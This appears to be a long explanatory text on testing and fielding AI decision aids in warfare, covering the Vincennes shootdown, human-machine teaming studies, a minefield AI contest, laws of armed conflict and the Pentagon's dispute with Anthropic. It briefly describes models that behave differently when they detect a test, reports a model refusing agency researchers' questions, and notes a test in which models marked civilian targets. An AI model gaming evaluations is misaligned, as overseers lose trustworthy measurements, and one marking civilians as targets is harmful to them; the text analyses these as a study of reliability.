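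A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass 3,000 trials and still fail much more often in service, because the trials measured only its behaviour under test. Running more trials of the same sort wouldn't help. But the evidence for this behaviour so far comes mostly from tests of honesty and obedience, and nobody has published a similar result for a military planning aid.

A planning aid that uses a language model would easily recognise a military test from its inputs. Exercise messages usually carry the word "exercise", the units have invented names, and the scenario starts at a convenient hour. Testers can measure how much these markings affect the plans by running the same scenario with and without them. The threat-ranking model could also respond to such clues, even though it has no concept of a test. If simulated tracks are smoother than real ones, it may have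 learned in training to rely on the smoothness.

The natural remedy is to test on real data. A ship could run a new aid silently during ordinary patrols, recording its rankings without showing them to the officer, and later compare them with what each track turned out to be. The aid's inputs would contain no sign of a test. A year of patrols could produce the huge number of harmless flights needed to measure false alarms, but it might include no missiles. For missiles, the navy would still depend on staged attacks and on bounds, such as the three-minute rule, that hold however the model behaves.

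## The case for designing operator and machine as one system

A navy that tests a threat-ranking aid on patrol without showing officers the rankings will learn how often the rankings are right, but not what officers would have done with them. Cognitive systems engineers, who study how people and machines do mental work together, think this test leaves out the most important part. They argue that the operator and machine should be designed and tested as one system, because a good operator and a good model can perform badly together.

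Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that engineers who analyse each component separately may miss behaviour that appears only when people and machines interact. They add that decision support can itself overload operators by giving them too much to follow or by behaving oddly. Some experimental evidence supports studying people and machines together. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), as summarised in an article in INCOSE's special issue, found that an AI alone detected fake reviews better than either people alone or people and AI together, but that the combination did best at classifying birds.

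### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), tapes from the ship's Aegis system show an aircraft climbing steadily in its assigned airway and sending a civilian identification code. It was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. Yet shortly before the captain fired, a petty officer repeatedly reported that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. His own console would have shown the altitude rising. The officer who advised the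 captain on air threats had the same readout but passed the reports on without checking it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

The investigators could not fully explain the false reports. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure he faces an attack misperceives information that doesn't fit. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a more mechanical explanation. The captain asked about the airliner using track number 4474. By then the computer had matched the airliner to another ship's track number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending, so the answer he got described the jet.

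Both explanations could be right, since the swapped number accounts for one answer and stress could account for a sailor repeating it. Engineers could prevent the swap by stopping the software from reusing a number that someone might still be asking about, but reducing scenario fulfilment calls for better displays and training.

The displays didn't help, because the large screens that the captain and his advisers watched could not show altitude in real time. Another device, which queried aircraft for identification codes, kept receiving replies from the distance its operator had set until he changed it by hand. It may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the crew labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter.

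Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". He also recommended that the Navy redesign its displays, for example by showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. In V-model terms, the equipment had passed verification, but the crew's use of it had failed validation.

A better display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports had decided whether the ship fired, because it was already in a gunfight and the aircraft had not answered repeated warnings. But General Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report "may have been pivotal".

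A second American ship, the *Sides*, also tracked the climb, and her captain correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner, although he had poorer data than the crew of the *Vincennes*. Naval History and Heritage Command writes that he kept this judgment to himself because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the *Vincennes* gave her crew a better picture of the situation.

### The Navy's display experiment

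The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The *AEGIS CIC Air Defense Simulation Thesis* recounts that the programme identified memory as one problem, because crews forgot or confused track numbers.

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first tested experienced officers on simulated coastal missions and found that existing systems served them poorly. They then designed a prototype around two ways these officers seem to reason. Often an officer recognises a familiar pattern and knows what to do. When the pattern is unclear, the officer builds a story to explain the evidence and looks for facts that don't fit. The prototype supported pattern recognition by plotting a track's height and distance over time. It supported story building by listing the evidence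 for and against an assessment, along with the assumptions needed to believe it.

In the main experiment, eight experienced command teams used their usual system either alone or with the prototype. Morrison and colleagues found that teams with the prototype sent fewer messages to clarify what was happening, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

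This is more relevant to the officer with track 31 than most of the evidence on explanation, because the participants were naval officers doing work close to hers. However, eight teams is a small sample, and the developers were testing their own design. Taking more defensive action is an improvement only if the threats are real, so a study of the *Vincennes* problem would need to count how often crews fired on airliners. The prototype also organised data for people to judge and contained no learned model whose ranking might be wrong.

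### Four stages of automation

Designers need a way to describe how much a machine does. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages that engineers can automate to different degrees.

| Stage | What the machine might do for track 31 |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detect the track and measure its speed and height |
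| Analysing information | Estimate its identity and arrival time, and rank it |
| Selecting a decision | Propose another radio challenge and then firing |
| Carrying out the action | Launch the missile |

At the decision stage, a machine can list every option, recommend one, act unless someone vetoes it, or act without telling anyone. Calling a whole system "70% automated" would hide these choices. On the *Vincennes*, Aegis collected much of the information, while the crew did most of the interpreting.

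The three researchers advised designers to consider first how each choice would affect the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skills, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. On these grounds they accepted high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, if it was reliable, but were wary of them for risky decisions.

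Later evidence mostly supports them. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but left people performing worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest once machines moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This is a reason for the warship's aid to rank tracks but not propose firing. In practice, however, the difference is small, because an officer with 140 seconds may treat the top track on a threat list as a recommendation to shoot.

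### Moving work when the operator is overloaded

A fixed division of work between operator and machine suits some moments of a watch better than others, so some engineers want the machine to take on more when the operator is struggling. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes research that estimates an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural measurements and uses the estimate to trigger assistance.

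A system that takes work away from overloaded operators needs a very accurate estimate of their workload. Suppose an officer is overloaded for 12 minutes of a four-hour watch, and a detector checks once a minute. If it recognises 90% of the overloaded minutes and wrongly reports overload in 5% of the other 228, it will raise about 11 correct alarms and 11 false ones. About half of the alarms will therefore lead the system to take work away from an officer who was coping.

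A simple trigger can also oscillate. When the machine takes over some of the work, the officer's load drops, so the machine hands the work back and her load rises again. Engineers can reduce this by using two thresholds. On a load scale from 0 to 1, the machine might take over above 0.8 and return the work only below 0.5. But the officer must still notice every handover. Patriot crews learned in 2003 how dangerous it can be when the same command has different effects in different modes.

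It also matters which tasks are automated. Kaber and colleagues (2005) tested adaptive automation in a simulated air traffic control task and found that people coped better when it took over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it took over analysis or decisions. For the warship, this suggests that under pressure the aid should take over jobs such as repeating radio challenges or filtering out confirmed airliners. The officer would keep doing the reasoning about track 31, and so would not have to reconstruct it when the automation switched off.

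### Designing for dependence on each other

In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and colleagues argued that the person and the machine usually need each other during the same piece of work, so designers should begin with those dependencies. They objected to the idea that each piece belongs to either the person or the machine, which dividing a task into stages can suggest.

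For each subtask, designers list whether the operator, the machine or both could do it, how reliably, and what help each could give the other. They then turn the dependencies between the two into requirements of three kinds. Observability means that each can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge. Predictability means that each can anticipate the other well enough to plan around it. Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

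For track 31, the aid calculates arrival times far better than the officer but depends on her to report the friendly jet with a dead radio. The hazard analysis requires the aid to show the air plan's age, which provides observability, and to let her mark a sector for a silent friendly aircraft, which provides directability. Predictability is easier to overlook. If track 31 jumps from fourth place to first while she is reaching for the screen, she may select the wrong aircraft, so the aid could keep the order fixed until she has finished.

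The institute used the method on its winning entry in DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge. This shows that a strong team found the method workable, but not how much the method contributed to the win.

Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turn similar ideas into fourteen rules of thumb, based on 120 articles and feedback from practitioners. The rules cover detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, seeing other perspectives and coordinating. One is to show data in context. Their example is a marathon runner whose healthy resting heart rate keeps setting off a hospital alarm because the threshold is set for an ordinary patient. Similarly, the officer cannot interpret an altitude of 12,000 feet without knowing whether it was 11,000 a few seconds ago.

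Jalaeian and colleagues also recommend always-visible graphs for complex, uncertain situations, and single numbers or pop-up warnings for simple ones. In the second round of feedback, thirteen practitioners each used the rules to assess two technologies. Their comments improved the wording, but the study didn't measure whether operators perform better with designs that follow the rules.

Some researchers doubt that a machine can be a full teammate. Humr and colleagues conclude that current systems cannot share awareness of a situation with people, partly because they cannot reason about what would have happened otherwise. Others would dispute this conceptual argument, especially for recent language models. Humr and colleagues also make the more practical point that two parties can have the same information and understand it differently. On the *Vincennes*, the captain and his crew used the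 same four digits to mean different aircraft. Designers can guard against such mismatches without deciding whether software can be aware.

### Who proposes, who approves and who can veto

George Washington University's team has tried to classify the ways a human and an AI can work together. According to INCOSE, the team's framework first groups them by whose action is strictly necessary to complete the task: the human's, the AI's or both. It also distinguishes them by who has to take the initiative, whether the human sees one plan or several, when she can step in, and whether she controls the system directly.

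| Arrangement | What would happen with track 31 |
|---|---|
| Human selector | The aid offers several responses and the officer chooses one |
| Human approver | The aid offers one response, which goes ahead only if she approves it |
| Command by veto | The machine fires unless she stops it in time |
| AI along the loop | She identifies the track and turns to the aid if she is unsure |
| Human along the loop | The machine identifies the track and turns to her if its confidence is low |

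Approval and veto could use the same screen, the same model and nearly the same wording, but they differ when the officer is too busy to respond. If she misses 5% of proposals, the ship fires in none of those cases under approval, even when the track is a missile, and in all of them under veto, even when the track is a friendly jet. A more accurate model would make fewer bad proposals, but the default would still decide whether the ship fires when she doesn't respond.

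The software also has to fit how people already share authority. The US Department of Defense reports that the captain of the *Vincennes* practised "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless their commander objects. This made him rely more heavily on what his air-warfare officer told him. If such a crew used an aid with a veto rule, a proposal could pass through two people without either actively agreeing to it.

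### The Trusted AI Challenge

SERC organised a contest on these questions, sponsored by the US Army's armaments centre at Picatinny Arsenal. According to SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025), the contest had three rounds from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and SERC selected seven university teams. Saliba (2025), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*, notes that Arizona missed the last round, which left six teams.

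The task was to get troops across a simulated minefield. Drones scanned the ground, an AI detector and a simulated human expert estimated where the mines were, and ground robots cleared a path. The students could not modify or retrain the detectors, whose training conditions didn't fully match the simulated terrain. They could change only the surrounding system, including how it combined and displayed the estimates and which one it used. Armies often face the same problem when they buy a finished component from a contractor.

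In the first round, the teams worked from a grid that listed the AI's accuracy on each of 100 squares. Accuracy was 94% to 96% on 58 squares, 62% to 73% on 23, and 56% or 57% on the other 19, which is not much better than guessing. The second round added a working simulation, and the third added more sensors and explicit lethality.

Virginia Tech's extension of the V-model adds trust requirements, design workshops with users and scenario-based training to the usual specifications and tests. The training shows operators when to rely on the system. People then take part in verification, and after delivery someone monitors trust and follows a set procedure to repair it when it breaks down. The extension is useful because it pairs a requirement about people with a test that involves people. Engineers would still have to choose a measurable requirement, such as a limit on how many wrong recommendations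 crews accept.

A University of Virginia team trained a policy to steer the vehicles. The reward depended on distance to the goal, scanning and encounters with hazards. The team added two metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy avoidance ratio | The share of the ground robot's moves that enter squares where the detector is less than 50% accurate | Lower |
| Surrounding scan confidence | The average predicted accuracy of the scanned squares around the robot | Higher |

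If a robot makes 40 moves and 2 of them enter such squares, its avoidance ratio is 5%. On the first-round grid, a robot that scanned all eight neighbouring squares would have a scan confidence of 66% in the sixth row and second column, and 95% in the second row and ninth column. An operator could use the difference to decide when to slow down or ask the human expert.

The metrics are simple enough for an operator to understand, which is an advantage over a learned policy. But the 50% threshold is hard to justify. No square on the first-round grid falls below it, so every route there would get a perfect avoidance ratio, even one entirely through the squares at 56%. Both metrics also depend on a correct estimate of the detector's accuracy. If the detector failed on a new kind of mine in every square, the robot could drive into one despite excellent scores.

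Purdue's team used a multi-armed bandit to look for the best division of work between the human and the AI. This method mostly picks whichever option has done best so far but sometimes tries the others. The results favoured the human on rocky and swampy ground and the AI on sandy and wooded ground. Trying the options is easy in a simulation, where the mine locations are known, but in a real minefield each trial could destroy a robot or kill someone.

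Stevens Institute ran thousands of randomised simulations, compared its system with humans working alone, and kept logs that people could review after a mission. Old Dominion displayed the AI's confidence alongside the terrain before the AI acted.

Seven judges assessed the teams' papers and presentations by rating their agreement with twelve positive statements, on topics such as engineering methods, risk monitoring and novelty, on a seven-point scale. The organisers dropped each team's highest and lowest scores and, Saliba adds, counted only scores from sponsor and industry judges. Each team's final score therefore reflects the opinions of at most five people.

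A simulated student contest can produce ideas and reveal practical difficulties, but it cannot show that soldiers would rely on these systems appropriately. The organisers simulated the human expert and set its reliability, and nobody's life depended on the choice of route. No real operators took part, so the judges did not score how often they accepted wrong advice. SERC lists evaluation with real operators as future work.

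In INCOSE's issue, the contest's organisers and researchers from the competing universities claim that the contest demonstrated that trust in AI is fundamentally a systems engineering problem. The rules made that conclusion hard to avoid because nobody could improve the detectors. The contest therefore could not show whether an army would gain more from a better arrangement or from a better model.

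### What allocation can gain

A small calculation shows why a better arrangement can help even when no component improves. Suppose the AI is 95% accurate on half the terrain and 56% accurate on the other half, while a human is 75% accurate everywhere. Then

AI alone: ½(95) + ½(56) = 75.5%,

human alone: 75%,

AI on its good half, human on the rest: ½(95) + ½(75) = 85%.

Neither has become any better, but the error rate has dropped from about 25% to 15%. The gain depends on knowing which terrain is which. If the system misidentifies a share *e* of each kind, the AI gets some squares it is bad at and the human gets some that the AI would have done better. Accuracy is then

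85 − 19.5*e* per cent.

When *e* is 10%, the pair still scores about 83%. The advantage disappears only when terrain identification is close to a coin toss, so a moderate error rate is tolerable.

Allocation is much more vulnerable to an unnoticed change in the AI's accuracy. Suppose the enemy lays a new kind of mine, and the AI's accuracy on the half of the squares it is good at falls from 95% to 60%. The system still sends those squares to the AI, so the pair scores ½(60) + ½(75) = 67.5%, which is worse than the human alone. Someone has to keep checking a sample of those squares, even though checking seems least necessary there.

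Accuracy may also be the wrong goal, since a missed mine does more harm than a detour. A more cautious arrangement would have the operator and the machine both examine every square and treat it as mined if either reports a mine. We assume that their errors are independent and that each is equally accurate on mined and clear squares.

| Arrangement | Mines missed | Clear squares wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
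| Allocation by terrain | 15% | 15% |
| Mined if either reports a mine | 6% | 43% |

The cautious rule misses fewer than half as many mines and works without knowledge of the terrain, but it takes more of the human's time and flags so many clear squares that the troops might find no path. Which rule is better depends on the mission. The independence assumption also matters, because the human and the machine may both miss a well-buried mine.

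### Singh and Szajnfarber's 21 arrangements

Aditya Singh and Zoe Szajnfarber of George Washington University used the contest's minefield to test how different arrangements cope with change. Their article in INCOSE's issue combines seven ways of classifying a road as clear or mined with three ways of choosing a route, for a total of 21 arrangements. They ran each environment 5,000 times.

They assumed that people's performance varies less across terrains than the AI's, but that people tire and the AI does not. Two of the arrangements matter most for decision aids. In the "human approver" arrangement, the AI classifies a road and the human accepts the answer if the AI's confidence is high enough for her. Otherwise, she classifies the road herself. In the "human-AI team", whether the human or the AI classifies the road depends on the terrain. This rule differs from Purdue's on swampy ground.

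| Terrain | AI accuracy | Human accuracy | Singh and Szajnfarber's rule | Purdue's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooded | 55–75% | 65–75% | AI | AI |
| Grassy | 65–75% | 75–85% | Human | Not stated |
| Swampy | 60–70% | 65–70% | AI | Human |
| Sandy | 80–85% | 70–80% | AI | AI |
| Rocky | 55–75% | 70–85% | Human | Human |

The rule gives swampy and wooded ground to the AI even though a fresh human has the higher average accuracy there. Fatigue may justify this, because each decision lowers the bottom of the human's simulated accuracy range by 0.3 points and the top by 0.2, so the midpoint falls by 0.25. The human starts 2.5 points ahead of the AI on swampy ground and loses that lead after 10 decisions, while the 12.5-point lead on rocky ground lasts for 50. A good allocation rule would therefore depend on how long the human has been working as well as the terrain.

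To test the effect of scale, Singh and Szajnfarber enlarged the map from 5 by 5 points to 15 by 15, with mines on a quarter of the roads. The arrangements that relied on a human alone or a human approver hit disproportionately more mines as the map grew. The human-AI team held up fairly well, and the AI alone performed steadily. The approver arrangement did worse because a tired human in this simulation classifies less accurately and also accepts the AI's answers at lower confidence.

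They then changed the environment by making the whole map one terrain. The human alone and the arrangement in which a human classifies first and turns to the AI when unsure were now among the most robust. The human approver was again among the most sensitive, and so was the arrangement in which the AI classifies first and passes doubtful cases to a human, although it is meant to combine the strengths of both. The human-AI team lost its advantage because a map with only one terrain leaves nothing to allocate.

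The arrangement with a human approver coped badly with both kinds of change. This matters because most military decision aids work roughly that way. However, the most robust arrangements were not always the fastest or safest, and a commander who knew the terrain in advance might do better with a specialised one.

Part of the result follows from the assumptions. Human performance had to decline on larger maps because the simulation made people tire, and Singh and Szajnfarber did not fit the rate of decline to observations of soldiers. The differences in how the arrangements responded to the same fatigue are more informative. In some respects the simulation was easier than real operations. A human was always available and never slowed down, and both human and AI knew exactly how accurate they were. Real models often report high confidence when they are wrong, which would worsen the performance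 of any arrangement that hands over only when confidence is low. Hitting a mine caused an hour's delay but never destroyed a vehicle, so the travel times make risky routes look better than they would to the troops.

The accuracy ranges also do not show which errors people and machines make. If a quarter of the roads were mined, a detector that always reported "clear" would be right 75% of the time but never find a mine.

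Singh and Szajnfarber suggest that changing the arrangement of operator and machine will often be easier than changing the model, so a unit might switch arrangements when it moves to new ground. They also warn about staffing. When a power cut in San Francisco stalled many of Waymo's driverless cars at once, the company's small remote support staff had far more cars to help than usual. A warship could have the same problem in a large raid if the decision aid passed 15 doubtful tracks to one officer in the same minute. A design that relies on handing cases to a person has to state how many that person can take at once and what the machine does with the rest.

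Only tests with crews can establish that number, and they are expensive. Testing all 21 arrangements on the five single terrains and the mixed map, with eight crews for each combination, would take 1,008 sessions. A navy could instead use simulation to eliminate most of the arrangements, then test the remaining two or three with crews. Those tests should probably include the human approver even if it does badly in simulation, because most crews already have that arrangement.

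## The dispute over how much must be shown before fielding

Testing even two or three arrangements with crews would take months, during which officers would work without the new aid. Some defence leaders would give it to them immediately and fix faults as they appear. Others would limit what it may recommend, or about whom, until it has proved reliable in tests.

### The argument for speed

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy memo committing the American armed forces to becoming "AI-first". The Department of War (2026), as the administration also calls the Defense Department, describes military AI in the memo as a race and accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

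Hegseth wants rapid fielding mainly because he believes adversaries gain from American delay. He also expects to learn more from use than from planning. He wants continuous field experiments in which operators give feedback within days and developers send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He also wants the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. He lists testing, certification, and contracting and hiring rules among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven leading projects is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for battle management and decision support.

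Maven's history supports the argument about learning, since soldiers using the system noticed the fault that appeared when the weather changed. But use reveals some faults much faster than others. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, a logistics aid that handles 5,000 requests a day would show it about five times a day, and someone would soon notice that spare parts were missing. The warship's aid might not be used against a single missile all year, so the same fault could go unnoticed.

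The 30-day target also leaves little time for live tests. A navy that launched ten target missiles a week could complete about 43 trials in 30 days. Even if none were missed, it could conclude only that the miss rate was probably below 7%. Hegseth's target applies to commercial models, mainly language models, which testers can run through thousands of simulated cases in a day. But they would still need to learn how crews used the new version.

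Hegseth plans to base future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. A usage count has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. Mission impact is a better measure, as long as someone determines which recommendations were right.

Supporters of early fielding can also argue that caution leads to deaths, although the memo gives no estimate of how many. An officer without a good aid may overlook a missile that the aid would have ranked first, and the resulting casualties would not appear in any test report.

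### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Hegseth had already shrunk the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether the services test their weapons properly. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included the failures of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the deployment of the best systems. His order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

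Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office has therefore regained about a quarter of the posts it lost. Its oversight list shrank, for several reasons, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the average load still rose from about 3 programmes per civilian post to 3.8 in January 2026. With June's 30 posts, it would have been nearly 6.

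The averages don't show the loss of expertise. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and didn't know enough to oversee some programmes. Members of the Senate and House armed services committees gave more detail in an August letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The order had also ended the office's contractor support, and staff told GAO they lost access to central test data for about two months. Of roughly 110 rapid-development efforts, only 15 were on the oversight list in February 2026. Critics of the cuts wrote the letter, and its figure of 126 civilian posts before the cuts conflicts with GAO's table.

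The older system of testing had faults too. The same letter cites a GAO report of December 2025 that criticised Pentagon policies for failing to involve testers early in most major programmes. That is a good reason to change when testers work and what they do, but a weak one for having fewer of them. A force that fields an aid early and improves it in use needs testers more often than a force that tests once, because it has to check whether each version is better than the last.

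### The Red Cross and the law of armed conflict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, argues for restriction. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* combines a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own observations. The ICRC accepts that decision aids can help commanders, who must consider the information available to them before an attack. But it urges caution about learned aids for decisions on force, particularly those that predict events or recommend actions. On the warship, this caution would apply more to a proposal to fire than to a display showing that track 31 is low, fast and silent.

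The ICRC's position rests on legal duties that bind people whatever software they use. Many of the detailed rules are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties.

| Duty | What it requires of an attacker |
|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects |
| Precautions | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose a time and method that limit civilian harm |
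| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage |

Suppose a planning aid proposes a noon strike on an air-defence radar beside a market and estimates that six civilians would die. The commander must first verify that the object is a military radar. If a night strike would work as well and the market would be empty, the duty to take precautions favours striking then. If only noon is possible, she must judge whether six deaths would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the radar. Software can estimate the number of deaths, but the ICRC insists that a person must judge whether that number is excessive.

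A screen that showed only the noon strike, with buttons to approve or reject it, would hide the night option from her. The ICRC calls this the "rubber stamp" trap, because one aid may combine several analyses that people used to do separately, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust the result. The ICRC therefore wants users to have time to think and to be able to understand the output, challenge it and check it against another source. It considers relying on a single aid's output "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to establish that a target is lawful.

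Some restrictions could depend on whether the aid assesses people or equipment. The ICRC warns that biased data can increase the risk to certain civilians, such as people with disabilities or police officers who carry weapons legitimately. An army might respond by letting an aid nominate radars and tanks as targets, but not individual people. In 2021 the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but it does not propose that rule for decision aids.

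None of these legal duties sets a maximum error rate, so a test team can't use the law alone to decide when an aid is ready. The duties also apply to advice from people, which can go unchecked too, as the false altitude reports did on the *Vincennes*. The case for special limits on software is therefore strongest if people examine its advice less carefully than a colleague's, or if it gives them far more advice than they can examine. Michel's report draws on interviews and existing research, and includes no new measurements of either condition. The ICRC's call for more time suits planned strikes better than air defence, where the officer can't extend the 140 seconds available.

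### What existing rules cover

The January memo also calls for "any lawful use" clauses in AI contracts. Under such a clause, a supplier adds no limits of its own, leaving only those set by law and the Pentagon's own policies. Some of the best-known rules on military AI barely cover decision aids.

| Rule | Does it cover a decision aid? | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon ethical principles for AI (2020) | Yes, in combat and elsewhere | AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable |
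| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Only as part of a weapon system | Human judgement over force, realistic testing and senior review of some autonomous weapons |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Yes | Lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and less bias |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Not if its purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security | None for exempt systems |

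The Pentagon's principles apply more widely than the other American rules. The "reliable" principle requires developers to define a system's uses and test it for those uses throughout its life. The "governable" principle requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A reviewer could cite these principles to object to an untested planning aid, but they don't specify how much testing is enough.

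Directive 3000.09 treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds and ranks possible targets. The threat-ranking aid, as part of the ship's missile system, would therefore probably need testing, but not the senior review that applies to some autonomous weapons. A platform like Maven is harder to classify because it isn't itself a weapon.

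Hegseth's memo doesn't mention the principles or the directive, but it orders the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy. The principles and the directive are departmental policy, not statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could in principle waive parts of them. It could not waive the legal duties that govern attacks or abolish the test office that Congress created.

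NATO kept its principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024, but they are political commitments that no court enforces. The EU exemption depends on purpose, so a company that sells the same planning aid to armies and commercial ports must still comply with the Act for the civilian use. EU lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that member states control their own defence policy and that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. A planning aid with only military uses is therefore subject to the international rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality, along with whatever each country adds.

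### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a public fight with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that defence and intelligence agencies already used Claude extensively for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. Anthropic wanted to keep two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In the full text, which an online forum reposted as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but argued that current models were not reliable enough for them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

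According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic said that operational decisions belong to the military, not to a private company. If both sides meant this, they agreed on how the military should use Claude at the time but disagreed about who could set limits on it later. Neither of Anthropic's limits covered decision aids as such.

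Talks broke down, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers. Anthropic challenged both designations in separate courts.

Anthropic won its challenge to the supply chain risk designation in California in August. The judge called the government's supporting record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

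On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, the majority did not think this law required malice by the supplier. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the majority found this fear reasonable.

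Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority still considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

For an engineer, a refusal is a failure. It belongs in the first row of the hazard analysis, with proposals that are missing when needed. Testers can measure the refusal rate by giving a model thousands of realistic requests and counting the refusals, whereas the legal summaries describe incidents without giving a rate. Testers would need to do this with any supplier's model, because a contract for "any lawful use" doesn't remove behavior that a model learned in training. Most companies that sell such models also control how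 they are trained and updated.

Opinion on the ruling divides partly over which kind of uncertainty people fear more. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of critical software creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing by 17 former officials, who fear that companies will stop building in safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for ones it dislikes.

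Yet other suppliers also report limits. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last exclusion might affect some decision aids, depending on what counts as automated.

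Anthropic has also moved its limits closer to decision aids. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that the company's rules of 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. It also reports that in a later outside test, the company's models still marked targets, including civilians, when asked.

The case is not over. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The Pentagon was already preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models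 by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Facts, acceptable risk and authority

Suppose a fleet expects 20 missile attacks in the coming year, and that crews without the new aid would fail to stop two of the missiles. A good aid would reduce the hits to one, but a bad aid would increase them to four. Let *q* be the probability that the aid is good. If the fleet fields it now and keeps it all year, the expected number of hits is

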